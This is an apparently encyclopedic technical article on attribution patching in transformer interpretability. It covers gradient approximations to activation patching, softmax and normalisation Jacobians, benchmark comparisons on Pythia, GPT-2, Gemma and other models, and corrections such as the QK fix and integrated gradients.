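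Emadi trained post-norm and pre-norm models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 updates. Training stalled in two of the three post-norm runs, where the weight gradients were below $10^{-5}$ in nearly all layers, compared with 0.04 in the last layer. In a pre-norm run, they mostly stayed between 0.02 and 0.06. These are weight gradients from early in training, so they only indirectly indicate how the gradients at component outputs behave in a finished model.

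### Shattered gradients

A gradient of reasonable size can still poorly predict the effect of a larger change. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. It first computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs for small untrained networks that take one number as input and have 200 neurons in each hidden layer. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but the gradients looked like white noise in a network with 24 layers and no skip connections (additions that let a signal bypass a layer).

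They then derived how the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls with the number of layers $L$:

| Network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No skip connections | $1/2^L$ |
| Skip connections, no normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation and rescaled blocks | roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ |

Here $\beta$ multiplies each block's output. At 24 layers, the first formula gives about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ and the second about 0.001. For a 100-layer network of the third kind, their model predicts a typical correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$.

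Shattering would be a serious problem for attribution patching, which uses the gradient at one activation to predict what happens at another. If the gradient changed almost at random between them, the estimate would carry little information. Ferrando and colleagues list shattering among the known problems of multiplying gradients by inputs.

There are reasons to expect less shattering in a language model. Pre-norm transformers have skip connections and normalise each block's input, as in the most favourable row of the table. The theorems also apply only to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. But their analysis covers networks without attention, so it doesn't quantify shattering in a transformer. The Jacobian measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts don't quantify it either, because they describe which directions the layers amplify,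 whereas shattering concerns how similar the gradients are at nearby activations.

### What softmax does to queries and keys

An attention head turns a list of scores $u$ into weights $s = \mathrm{softmax}(u)$. The Jacobian of this step is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \mathrm{diag}(s) - s s^{\top},$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ is the matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Raising the score of one position raises its own weight at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers the weight of each other position $i$ at the rate $s_i s_j$. The changes add up to zero because the weights must still add up to one.

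To see what this does to the gradient, consider one query $q$ with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, where $u_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ and $d$ is the length of the query. Let $g_o$ be the gradient at the head's weighted sum of values. Then $h_j = g_o \cdot v_j$ is the rate at which the metric rises with the weight on position $j$, and $\bar h = \sum_j s_j h_j$ is the average of these rates under the current weights. The gradients are

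$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j s_j (h_j - \bar h)\, k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\, s_j (h_j - \bar h)\, q, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = s_j\, g_o.$$

The last two are for a single query; the full gradient at a key or value is the sum of the contributions from all the queries that can attend to it.

A query or key therefore has a large gradient only if moving attention between positions would change the metric. If all the attended values have the same effect on the metric, $h_j - \bar h$ is zero for each of them, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero when one position has all the weight, because $\bar h$ then equals that position's $h_j$ and every other $s_j$ is zero. The value at that position still receives the full gradient $g_o$.

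With two positions, $h = (1, 0)$ and equal attention weights, the derivative of the metric with respect to the first position's score is 0.25. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Replacing the query could still shift attention to the other position and change the metric substantially, which is how saturated attention produces false negatives.

Attention can be quite uneven without losing sensitivity. Emadi shows that if no score changes by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, the weights can change by at most $\theta\epsilon$ in total, to first order, where

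$$\theta = 4 \max_S\, p(S)\,\big(1 - p(S)\big)$$

and $p(S)$ is the total weight on a set of positions $S$. The weights $(0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1)$ give the maximum value of 1, because they can be split into two equal halves. If one position has a weight of 0.9, $\theta$ is 0.36, and if it has all the weight, $\theta$ is zero.

In Emadi's pre-norm models, the median $\theta$ was at least 0.995 at every layer and checkpoint sampled, even though attention became much more concentrated during training. A minority of queries had attention weights close to 0.9 on one position and much lower sensitivity. The runs covered only early training, so they do not show how common such queries are in a finished model.

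### The Jacobian of normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by the standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Ignoring the learned scale, a constant factor and a small number that prevents division by zero, RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, $n(x) = x / \lVert x \rVert$. The length $r = \lVert x \rVert$ has the derivative $x^{\top}/r$, so

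$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial x} = \frac{I}{r} - \frac{x x^{\top}}{r^3} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \hat x \hat x^{\top}\right), \qquad \hat x = \frac{x}{r}.$$

The factor $1/r$ makes the gradient smaller when the stream is longer. The bracket removes the part of any change that points along $x$, because changing the length of $x$ doesn't change the normalised vector. The version in *DNT* (2025), which includes the small number and the learned scale, removes almost all of that part.

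Multiplying this Jacobian by $x$ gives zero. Gradient times activation for the whole final residual stream is therefore zero for any metric computed from the logits, even though deleting that stream would remove everything the model has computed. The final stream is also the sum of all the component outputs at that position, so the components' direct-path scores must sum to zero, and some components will look harmful only because their scores must offset those of components that look helpful.

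For example, if one component writes $(3, 0)$ and another writes $(0, 4)$, the stream is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5 and normalises to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the metric $M$ be the first coordinate of the normalised vector, here 0.6. Removing the first component changes the normalised vector to $(0, 1)$ and lowers $M$ to 0, while removing the second changes it to $(1, 0)$ and raises $M$ to 1.

The gradient of $M$ at $(3, 4)$ is

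$$\tfrac{1}{5}\big[(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8)\big] = (0.128, -0.096).$$

An alternative is to treat the length in the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. The gradient is then $(0.2, 0)$. The estimated effect of removing a component is minus the dot product of its output with the gradient:

| Removed component | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Denominator held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
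| $(3, 0)$ | $-0.6$ | $-0.384$ | $-0.6$ |
| $(0, 4)$ | $+0.4$ | $+0.384$ | $0$ |

The ordinary gradient underestimates the first component's effect by about a third but is nearly right about the second's. Fixing the denominator makes the first estimate exact but the second zero. The second component affects $M$ only by making the stream longer, which shrinks the first coordinate after normalisation, and a fixed denominator removes that effect.

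### Whether to hold the denominator fixed

Ferrando and colleagues note that layer normalisation becomes a linear operation plus a constant if its standard deviation is fixed, which makes it easy to combine with the next layer. Nanda had expected gradient estimates to be nearly perfect for the residual stream near the end of the model, where little computation remains, but found that normalisation made them fail badly. He suggests treating the normalisation factors as constants, which he considers principled if the model does not use normalisation to compute anything meaningful and "pretty broken" if it does.

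The problem should be smaller for single heads or neurons. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually almost at right angles, so a small change normally overlaps little with the stream, and the Jacobian removes little of the change. A change to the entire stream can overlap with it a great deal.

Kramár and colleagues analysed the choice in a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the clean stream is $(1, 0)$ and the replacement is $(0, 1)$, the true output after patching is $(0, 1)$. Holding the denominator fixed predicts this exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts $(1, 1)$. But if the replacement is $(0.9, 0.1)$, the ordinary gradient's prediction is off by 0.012 and the fixed-denominator prediction is off by 0.094.

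In this model, a fixed denominator is better whenever the two streams are more than 60 degrees apart, unless the replacement is more than twice as long as the original. It is usually worse when the angle between them is small. Kramár and colleagues conclude that it would probably help when patching whole residual streams, but generally not with the heads and neurons in their experiments. They did not test this in a language model. Holding the denominator fixed is a mild case of a broader approach in which researchers replace the true gradient with a different backward rule.

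### Why larger components are less linear

The gradient estimate for an MLP block is exactly the sum of the estimates for its neurons, but the block's error can be much larger than the sum of the neurons' errors. Suppose a block has 100 neurons, and patching any one of them changes the metric by 0.01 to first order, with a second-order correction of 0.0001. The error for each neuron is about 1%. If all the neurons move the stream in the same direction, patching them together multiplies the first-order effect by 100 and the second-order correction by $100^2$. Both become 1, so the error is as large as the estimate. If the neurons' effects do not interact, the correction grows only to 0.01, and the error stays at 1%.

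Large activations also tend to carry several pieces of information that later layers use together. Nanda gives the example of a name-mover head, which depends on both which name is repeated and where the names are. Suppose a metric is the product of two features, $L = ab$, and both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Restoring both raises the metric from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $(0, 0)$ is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A zero estimate would be correct for patching only one feature, which has no effect.

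The gradient estimate also depends on where researchers measure a component. Kramár and colleagues score each neuron after its nonlinear activation function instead of before it. This doesn't change the measured effect of patching, but the gradient estimate no longer has to approximate that function.

The quality of the estimate depends on more than size. In Nanda's test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block, but good for attention heads and for the outputs of the attention blocks and the other MLP blocks. He suggests that the first MLP block acts as an extension of the token embeddings, whose structure is more discrete than continuous. Its output also makes up a large part of the early residual stream, which has a small norm.

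Kramár and colleagues recommend gradient estimates mainly for heads and neurons. They are less confident in them for whole layers or groups of neighbouring layers, where they suggest ordinary activation patching. If a long prompt means this requires too much compute, they suggest patching many layer positions together, then testing individual positions only in the groups with a large combined effect.

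## How closely gradient scores match measured ablation effects

To test gradient scores, researchers choose a model and task small enough that they can run every ablation, then compare the measured effects with the estimates. The scores usually place most of the important heads and neurons near the top. They predict the sizes of the largest effects much less accurately, and occasionally rank an important component so low that a researcher would never test it.

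### Measures of agreement

Kendall's $\tau$ is a rank correlation computed over all pairs of components. It is the fraction of pairs that the estimates put in the same order as the measured effects, minus the fraction that they put in the opposite order, so it ranges from $-1$ to 1. Top-$K$ recall is the fraction of the $K$ components with the largest measured effects that are also among the $K$ with the largest estimates.

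Neither measure depends on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the measured ones. To measure that, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) averages the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest measured effects, then divides by the range of the measured effects.

Kramár and colleagues instead count the forward passes needed to find the true top $K$. A researcher tests components one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, and must continue until the last of the true top $K$ has had its turn. The cost is therefore

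$$C_K = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{n \,\in\, \text{true top } K} \text{rank}(n),$$

where $C_{\text{est}}$ is the cost of computing the estimates and $\text{rank}(n)$ is the position of component $n$ in the estimated order.

These measures can disagree. Suppose five components have measured effects of 10, 6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and consider three sets of estimates:

| Estimates | Kendall's $\tau$ | Top-2 recall | Error on the top two | Tests to find the top two |
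|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 1 | 100% | 40% | 2 |
| 10, 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% | 30% | 5 |
| 10, 6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 2 |

The first set halves every effect, so the order is correct but the sizes are wrong. The second misses the second-largest component, and the third only reorders the three weakest. Kendall's $\tau$ is the same for the last two because it gives every pair equal weight, including pairs in which neither component matters. Most of a model's heads have very little effect on any one task, so a modest $\tau$ may only mean that the estimates put those heads in an arbitrary order.

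### A benchmark on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of attribution patching, using four models from Pythia, an open family built for research, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They tested individual MLP neurons in one set of experiments and each attention head's query, key, value and output in the other. In both, they treated each token position separately and used the negative log-probability of the clean prompt's answer as the metric.

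Measuring every true effect takes a great deal of compute, so many of the experiments used a single pair of prompts:

| Test | Clean prompt | Source of the replacement activations |
|---|---|---|
| City | Names Barcelona and asks for the country | The same prompt with Beijing |
| IOI | Michael and Jessica go to a bar, and Michael gives a drink to... | The same sentence, but Ashley gives the drink |
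| Random | A fragment of ordinary text | An unrelated fragment |
| IOI, many pairs | 120 prompts built from six names | Matching prompts with a third name |
| "A" or "an" | 100 prompts that need "a" before a noun | Matching prompts that need "an" |

Attribution patching has been compared with four other ways of deciding which components to test first. The simplest, called iterative, patches components one by one in random order. With many prompt pairs, it can do somewhat better by measuring each component on a few pairs and then fully testing those whose effects look largest so far.

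Subsampling patches random sets of components, including each component with a small probability $p$ (1% or 3% in these experiments), and measures the effect of patching each whole set. The estimate for a component is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. If effects add up, this estimate is correct on average. If components interact in pairs, the average estimate is off by $p$ times the component's total interaction with the others. For example, a component with an effect of 1 and a total interaction of 5 would have an average estimate of 1.15 when $p = 0.03$.

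The blocks method divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group as a unit, then tests individual components from the groups with the largest effects. With 100,000 components in groups of 250, ranking the groups takes 400 forward passes, and searching one of them takes 250 more. The hierarchical method repeatedly splits groups into three smaller ones. If only one component out of a million had any effect, this method would find it in about 38 passes. But a real model has many relevant components, and a group can look unimportant because the effects inside it cancel.

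Attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than any of these methods. Kramár and colleagues summarise each method in a single number, its cost relative to an ideal search that tests components in their true order:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\,\log (C_K / K)}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right).$$

An ideal search scores 1. The weight $1/K$ makes the search for the top 10 to 100 components count about as much as the search for the top 100 to 1,000. Two corrections, one for attention queries and keys and one for effects that cancel, improved the method's recall further.

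Most of the errors were in a few components. On the city and IOI pairs, the compute needed to find all of the true top $K$ components rose sharply wherever one of them had a very low estimate. Requiring only 90% of the top $K$ removed most of this extra compute. Many of the badly underestimated components in the 12-billion-parameter model were queries and keys.

The method was only somewhat less effective on the random pair than on carefully matched prompts, even though matching keeps the change small and specific. It also continued to work well when the researchers averaged over many pairs, although there was less reason to correct for cancelled effects there because cancellation tended to affect particular prompts.

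The benchmark covers one model family and a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimates were to the measured effects or how often they were too high, because they assume that anyone who needs a component's exact effect will measure it.

### Screening by gradient, then verifying by ablation

The benchmark's cost formula matches the practice that Kramár and colleagues and Nanda recommend, which is to ablate the highest-scoring components first. Underestimating a component delays its ablation by the number of places it drops in the ranking, and a researcher who can run only a fixed number of ablations may not reach it.

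In Zhang and Wang's example from the IOI task in GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 (both counted from zero) had a measured effect of 0.765 but an estimated effect of 0.174. This head belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. It ranked 7th by measured effect and 27th by estimated effect, so a researcher testing heads in the estimated order would have needed at least 27 tests to find the true top seven. Another table in the same paper shows attribution patching recovering all of the top ten heads for this model and task. The two results can't both describe the same ranking, so they probably come from different runs.

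Overestimates can also hide real effects. If enough of them rank near the top of the list, they use up the budget and push components with real effects below the cut-off.

An important component may remain among those a researcher has not verified. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical check for this. The researcher sets aside the highest-scoring components (the top 1,024 in their example) and uses subsampling to estimate the effects of the others. For each remaining component, a $t$-test compares the sampled sets that contain it with those that don't, to determine whether the data rule out an effect of at least some size $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ that the data rule out for every remaining component is an upper bound, at the chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the search missed.

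In one test on a single prompt pair, the bound settled fairly early at about the size of the largest missed effect. With many pairs, each random set can use a different pair, so the check needs far less compute per pair than verifying the top 1,024 components. The check assumes that the measured set effects are roughly normally distributed and that components interact little, which Kramár and colleagues found to be mostly true.

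Verifying some components' scores can also improve the estimates for untested components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from the observation that the errors have a pattern. In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many components had errors of the same sign on a single prompt, and a component's errors on some prompts tended to recur on others.

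Guided-AP uses part of the budget to check a sample of components spread evenly across high and low estimates. It adds the sample's median error to every estimate that it will not check. The rest of the budget goes to the components with the highest estimates, as in ordinary screening. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 ablations per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time entirely on the highest estimates.

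The gain is larger when the same task runs over thousands of prompts, because exact measurements on a few of them can be used to estimate the gradient's typical error for each head. For factual completion in two Qwen models, adding this typical error to each head's average estimate removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages. Averaging over more prompts would not have removed it, since errors that recur with the same sign don't cancel.

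Zhang and colleagues aim to estimate effects accurately across all components, while Kramár and colleagues aim for a complete list of the largest effects. The best components to test may differ for these two goals. When a large estimate is already almost exact, an ablation confirms that the component matters but hardly improves the accuracy of the whole set of estimates.

### Error rates across models and tasks

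Zhang and Wang tested the model sizes that the Pythia benchmark left out. They compared attribution patching with activation patching for every attention head in six models of up to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the correct token as the metric. The error column below shows their error measure for the five heads with the largest true effects. Overlap is top-5 recall, and a dash means that the paper gives no figure.

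| Model | Task | Error on the top five | Top-five overlap | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18.1% | 87.6% | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3% | 81.6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 14.8% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 16.5% | 86.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.8% | 77.6% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 44.1% | 69.5% | 0.69 |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-than | 35.7% | 74.3% | 0.58 |
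| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-than | 19.5% | – | – |
| Pythia-410M | Factual | 68.7% | 31.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Factual | 41.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual | 51.7% | 47.3% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 53.2% | 46.2% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual | 60.8% | – | – |

The table omits the lowest error rate in the paper, 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, because it is doubtful. Zhang and Wang note that the task needs a two-digit number to be a single token, but Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers. They call the combination incompatible and leave most of its row blank, and it is missing from their ranking tables. The other error rates range from 14.8% to 68.7%.

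The error depends more on the task than on the model. It is between 15% and 22% on IOI and between 42% and 69% on factual completion, with no clear trend as models grow. The factual estimates are poor. If the five largest effects were 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and the smallest effect in the model was 0, guessing zero for all five would give an error of 58%, which is within the range for factual completion.

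Part of the difference may come from the prompts. The corrupted IOI prompt swaps a name, but for the other two tasks Zhang and Wang replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. In the greater-than sentence, this position comes before the start year, so the experiment does not isolate the year comparison that Hanna and colleagues studied. In a factual prompt, a random token can damage the subject or the grammar, which changes many things at once. Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails, and an ablation with such a loosely controlled prompt is itself hard to interpret.

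The measures disagree here much as they did in the five-component example. Gemma-2-2B has the highest rank correlation on factual completion, 0.72, but the estimates of its five largest effects are off by half the full range. Pythia-410M has the lowest correlation on IOI, 0.35, even though the five heads with the highest average estimates are the true top five. Many of its 384 heads have little effect, and differences in how these are ranked probably explain most of the low correlation.

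The match also depends on whether scores are averaged over prompts. Zhang and Wang computed the correlations from scores averaged over all prompts before ranking, while the overlap percentages appear to be averages of separate rankings for each prompt. For Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, the averaged scores identify all of the true top five heads, but on a typical prompt the overlap is less than half. The scores are therefore likely to be less reliable for explaining a single output than for finding the heads that matter for a task in general.

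Error rates are also much lower for a typical head than for the heads with the largest effects. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median relative error was 4.1% over all heads and prompts, compared with 68.7% for the top five heads. Most heads change little between the two prompts, so a linear estimate is accurate for them. The few heads with large effects are the most interesting but also the hardest to estimate, because their outputs tend to change most.

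### What makes the estimates more accurate

The type of component makes a large difference. These are Zhang and Wang's median relative errors on factual prompts:

| Component | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | – |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| Whole residual stream after a layer | 45.4% | 42.1% |

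The two neuron rows describe the same ablation and differ only in whether the estimate has to approximate the activation function. Scoring neurons after the activation function therefore improves accuracy without extra computation.

The results for heads and the residual stream agree with Nanda's test on GPT-2 small. Nanda's estimates were good for most whole MLP blocks, but Zhang and Wang measured a median error of 45.6% for MLP blocks and 5.4% for heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual prompts.

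Zhang and Wang tested even smaller components, the features of pretrained sparse autoencoders. They split the residual stream of GPT-2 small into 24,576 features at each of two layers, then patched the roughly 2,500 features per layer that had a measurable effect on 50 IOI prompts. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9.

This was a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true effect, and a few features with large effects can dominate it. The average absolute errors were also small, 0.00005 and 0.0007, but they are hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the effects. The result fits the pattern that a gradient can predict the effect of changing a small part of the stream even where it fails for the stream as a whole. But it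 comes from one small model and one task, and doesn't show that the features capture everything in the stream.

A larger activation difference generally makes the estimate worse, as the Taylor expansion predicts. In Pythia-1B, the median error for heads was 12.8% when the replacement came from another prompt in the set. It was 42.6% in a run with random tokens that happened to produce unusually large differences, although that run contained only 320 measurements.

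The choice of metric had a smaller effect. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, scored before their activation function, the error was 40.9% with log-probability, 38.9% with the logit difference and 33.3% with the correct token's logit alone. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap. Using a logit removes the curvature of the final softmax, but not that of the neuron's activation function or the final normalisation. In the Pythia benchmark, Kramár and colleagues saw little sign that the ranking depended on the metric.

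### Agreement with one kind of ablation but not another

All the first-order estimates for a component use the same gradient, but each kind of ablation changes the activation to a different value. Suppose a component outputs 2, and the metric rises with the output until the output reaches 1, then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect of any ablation is zero. That is correct for patching the output to 1.5, which has no effect, but wrong for zero ablation, which lowers the metric by 1.

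In real models, neither zero ablation nor patching is consistently easier to estimate. Zhang and Wang report these median errors for attention heads:

| Model and task | Activation from another prompt | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 17.0% | 19.2% |

The direction of patching can matter too. The main results in the Pythia benchmark are for noising. When Kramár and colleagues tried denoising on the 120 IOI pairs in the 12-billion-parameter model, even the corrected version of attribution patching ranked components noticeably less well, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Nanda had used denoising from the start, so evidence from one direction may not apply to the other.

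Agreement with single ablations may not be the right test if the aim is to remove many components together. Michel and colleagues pruned heads from their translation model and BERT in order of gradient score, then repeated the pruning in order of how much performance fell when each head was removed alone. The gradient order preserved performance better, even though the gradient can't have measured the single-head effects more accurately than the ablations did. But ablating one head leaves all the others in place to compensate for it, and those others may be pruned next.

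## Important components with almost no gradient

Kramár and colleagues attribute many of attribution patching's worst underestimates in Pythia-12B to saturated attention, where the softmax's gradient is close to zero. The two main remedies are to recompute the attention weights exactly or to average the gradient over activations between the clean and corrupted values.

### Attention over two keys

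Suppose a query can attend to two positions, with scores $u_1$ and $u_2$. The softmax weight on the first depends only on the gap between them:

$$s_1 = \frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1} + e^{u_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}} = \sigma(u_1 - u_2).$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If the gap on the clean prompt is 6, the first position has a weight of 0.998. If patching the query moves the gap to $-2$, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of $-0.878$. But the softmax Jacobian gives a slope of only $s_1(1 - s_1) \approx 0.0025$ at the clean gap. Multiplying this slope by the change of $-8$ in the gap predicts a change of $-0.020$ in the weight, about 45 times too small. Adding the second-order Taylor term gives only $-0.098$, because the curvature at 6 is also close to zero.

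The estimate is much more accurate in the other direction. At a gap of $-2$ the slope is 0.105, so the denoising estimate is $+0.840$, close to the true change of $+0.878$. Denoising doesn't help when the slope is near zero at both ends, as when the gap moves between 6 and $-6$.

The linear estimate can also be too large. At a gap of 0 the slope is 0.25, so moving the gap to $-8$ gives an estimated change of $-2$, but the weight can fall by only 0.5.

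The final softmax causes the same kind of error because it makes log-probability saturate. If the correct token has a probability of 99.9% and a patch lowers its logit by 10, its log-probability falls by 3.14, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.01.

### Recomputing the attention weights

Ordinary attribution patching uses a linear approximation for everything after the query or key. Kramár and colleagues instead compute the first operation, the attention softmax, exactly and use the gradient only from the attention weights onward. They call this the QK fix. For queries, the steps are:

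1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the query at each position.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights. A backward pass gives the gradient $h_j$ at the weight on each position $j$.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the patched attention weights.
4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply by the gradients and add up the products.

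The estimate for a query $q$ is therefore

$$\hat I(q) = \sum_j \left(s_j^{\text{patched}} - s_j^{\text{clean}}\right) h_j.$$

If the metric in the two-key example rises one for one with the weight on the first position, so that $h = (1, 0)$, the fix gives exactly $-0.878$. It still treats later layers as linear, so it does not correct for saturation there.

Keys take more work, because patching the key at position $t$ changes one score in the softmax of every query that can attend to it. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the obvious method recomputes up to $T$ weights for each of $T$ queries and $T$ keys, or about $T^3$ operations per head. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to about $T^2$. Since only one score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another, and the weight on position $t$ again follows a sigmoid. If the score changes by $\Delta u_t$, the new weight $s'_t$ satisfies

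$$\log\frac{s'_t}{1 - s'_t} = \log\frac{s_t}{1 - s_t} + \Delta u_t.$$

The effect through this query is then

$$\frac{s'_t - s_t}{1 - s_t}\,\big(h_t - \bar h\big), \qquad \bar h = \sum_j s_j h_j,$$

and the key's estimate is the sum over all the queries.

For example, suppose the weights are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $h = (1, 0.5, 0)$. Patching the first key lowers its score by 1.39, which reduces its weight to 0.2 and raises the others to 0.48 and 0.32. The effect is $-0.3 + 0.09 = -0.21$. With $\bar h = 0.65$, the formula gives the same answer, $-0.6 \times 0.35 = -0.21$, without computing the other two new weights. The published algorithm uses logarithms to keep the calculation numerically stable when one position has nearly all the weight.

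Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, because it adds roughly two rounds of attention calculations and no MLP calculations.

On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts in Pythia-12B, many of the underestimated queries and keys greatly changed at least one attention weight when replaced, as expected if the attention was saturated. The fix removed many of these false negatives and accounted for most of the total improvement on that prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend the fix for attention components even when averaging over many pairs.

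MLP neurons have a similar problem. A neuron with a ReLU activation outputs zero when its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. If patching an earlier component moves the input from $-1$ to 2, the output rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at $-1$ is zero, so the estimated effect through this neuron is zero. Scoring a neuron after its activation function avoids the problem when the neuron itself is patched. The score of an edge into an MLP still depends on the activation function's slope.

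For those edges, Kramár and colleagues propose estimating the change in the neuron's input linearly, then calculating the neuron's output exactly and multiplying by the gradient at that output. This requires no extra multiplications when the receivers are single neurons. When the receiver is a whole MLP block, each edge needs a dot product for every neuron in the block instead of one.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

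Integrated gradients can handle any differentiable function, including a saturated softmax. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to score a network's input features, such as pixels or tokens. It moves the activation in a straight line from $a$ to $a + \delta$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla L(a + t\delta)\, dt.$$

In practice, a sum over a few points replaces the integral. In the two-key example, we can divide the path from 6 to $-2$ into four equal parts and take the slope at the middle of each:

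| Gap | Slope |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.0452 |
| 1 | 0.1966 |
| $-1$ | 0.1966 |

The average slope is 0.1113, which multiplied by $-8$ gives $-0.890$. This is within 1.4% of the true change.

With enough points, the answer becomes exact. By the chain rule, $\delta \cdot \nabla L(a + t\delta)$ is the rate at which the metric changes as $t$ increases, so integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the total change, $L(a + \delta) - L(a)$. The scores of all the quantities that move along the path therefore add up to the total change in the metric, which is called the completeness property.

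For a single component, completeness means that integrated gradients reproduce the effect of activation patching. But integrated gradients require a forward and a backward pass for every point on the path, while patching gives the same result in one forward pass. Using integrated gradients on one component at a time therefore only makes sense for dividing the component's effect among its parts, such as the neurons in a layer, or for checking another estimate. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses them as a check in models ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m. After training converged, attribution patching scores were negatively correlated with the measured patching effects.

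Using less compute than ablation requires many components to share one path. Completeness then applies only to the sum of their scores, and a component's score may differ from the effect of patching it alone. For example, suppose both features in the earlier metric $L = ab$ move from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for each feature rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The scores correctly sum to 1, but changing either feature alone has no effect. When both features move from 1 to 0, each gets $-0.5$, but patching either one alone lowers the metric by 1.

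A path can also cover just one operation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses integrated gradients to divide a single attention weight among the upstream contributions to the attention scores. The path starts with all scores at zero, where attention is uniform, and ends at the actual scores. Suppose that in the two-key example, one contribution adds 4 to the gap and another adds 2. They receive 0.332 and 0.166, which together account for the rise in the weight from 0.5 to 0.998. The ordinary gradient would give them 0.010 and 0.005. The researchers use 64 steps, but each step only requires recomputing a softmax, not running the model.

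### Variants that share the name

Papers use "integrated gradients" for several methods that move different activations. With $m$ steps, their costs are:

| What moves between corrupted and clean | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|
| The input embeddings | $m$ |
| All component outputs in one layer | $m$ per layer |
| All component outputs in every layer at once | $m$ |
| One component's output | $m$ per component |

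*The input embeddings.* This is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced. The model runs on blends of the corrupted and clean embeddings, $e_{\text{corr}}$ and $e_{\text{clean}}$. The score for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$s(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}\right|_{e_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})}.$$

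Every component recomputes its output from the blend, so one backward pass per step is enough for all the edges. The last step uses the clean prompt, so with $m = 1$ the method is ordinary edge attribution patching.

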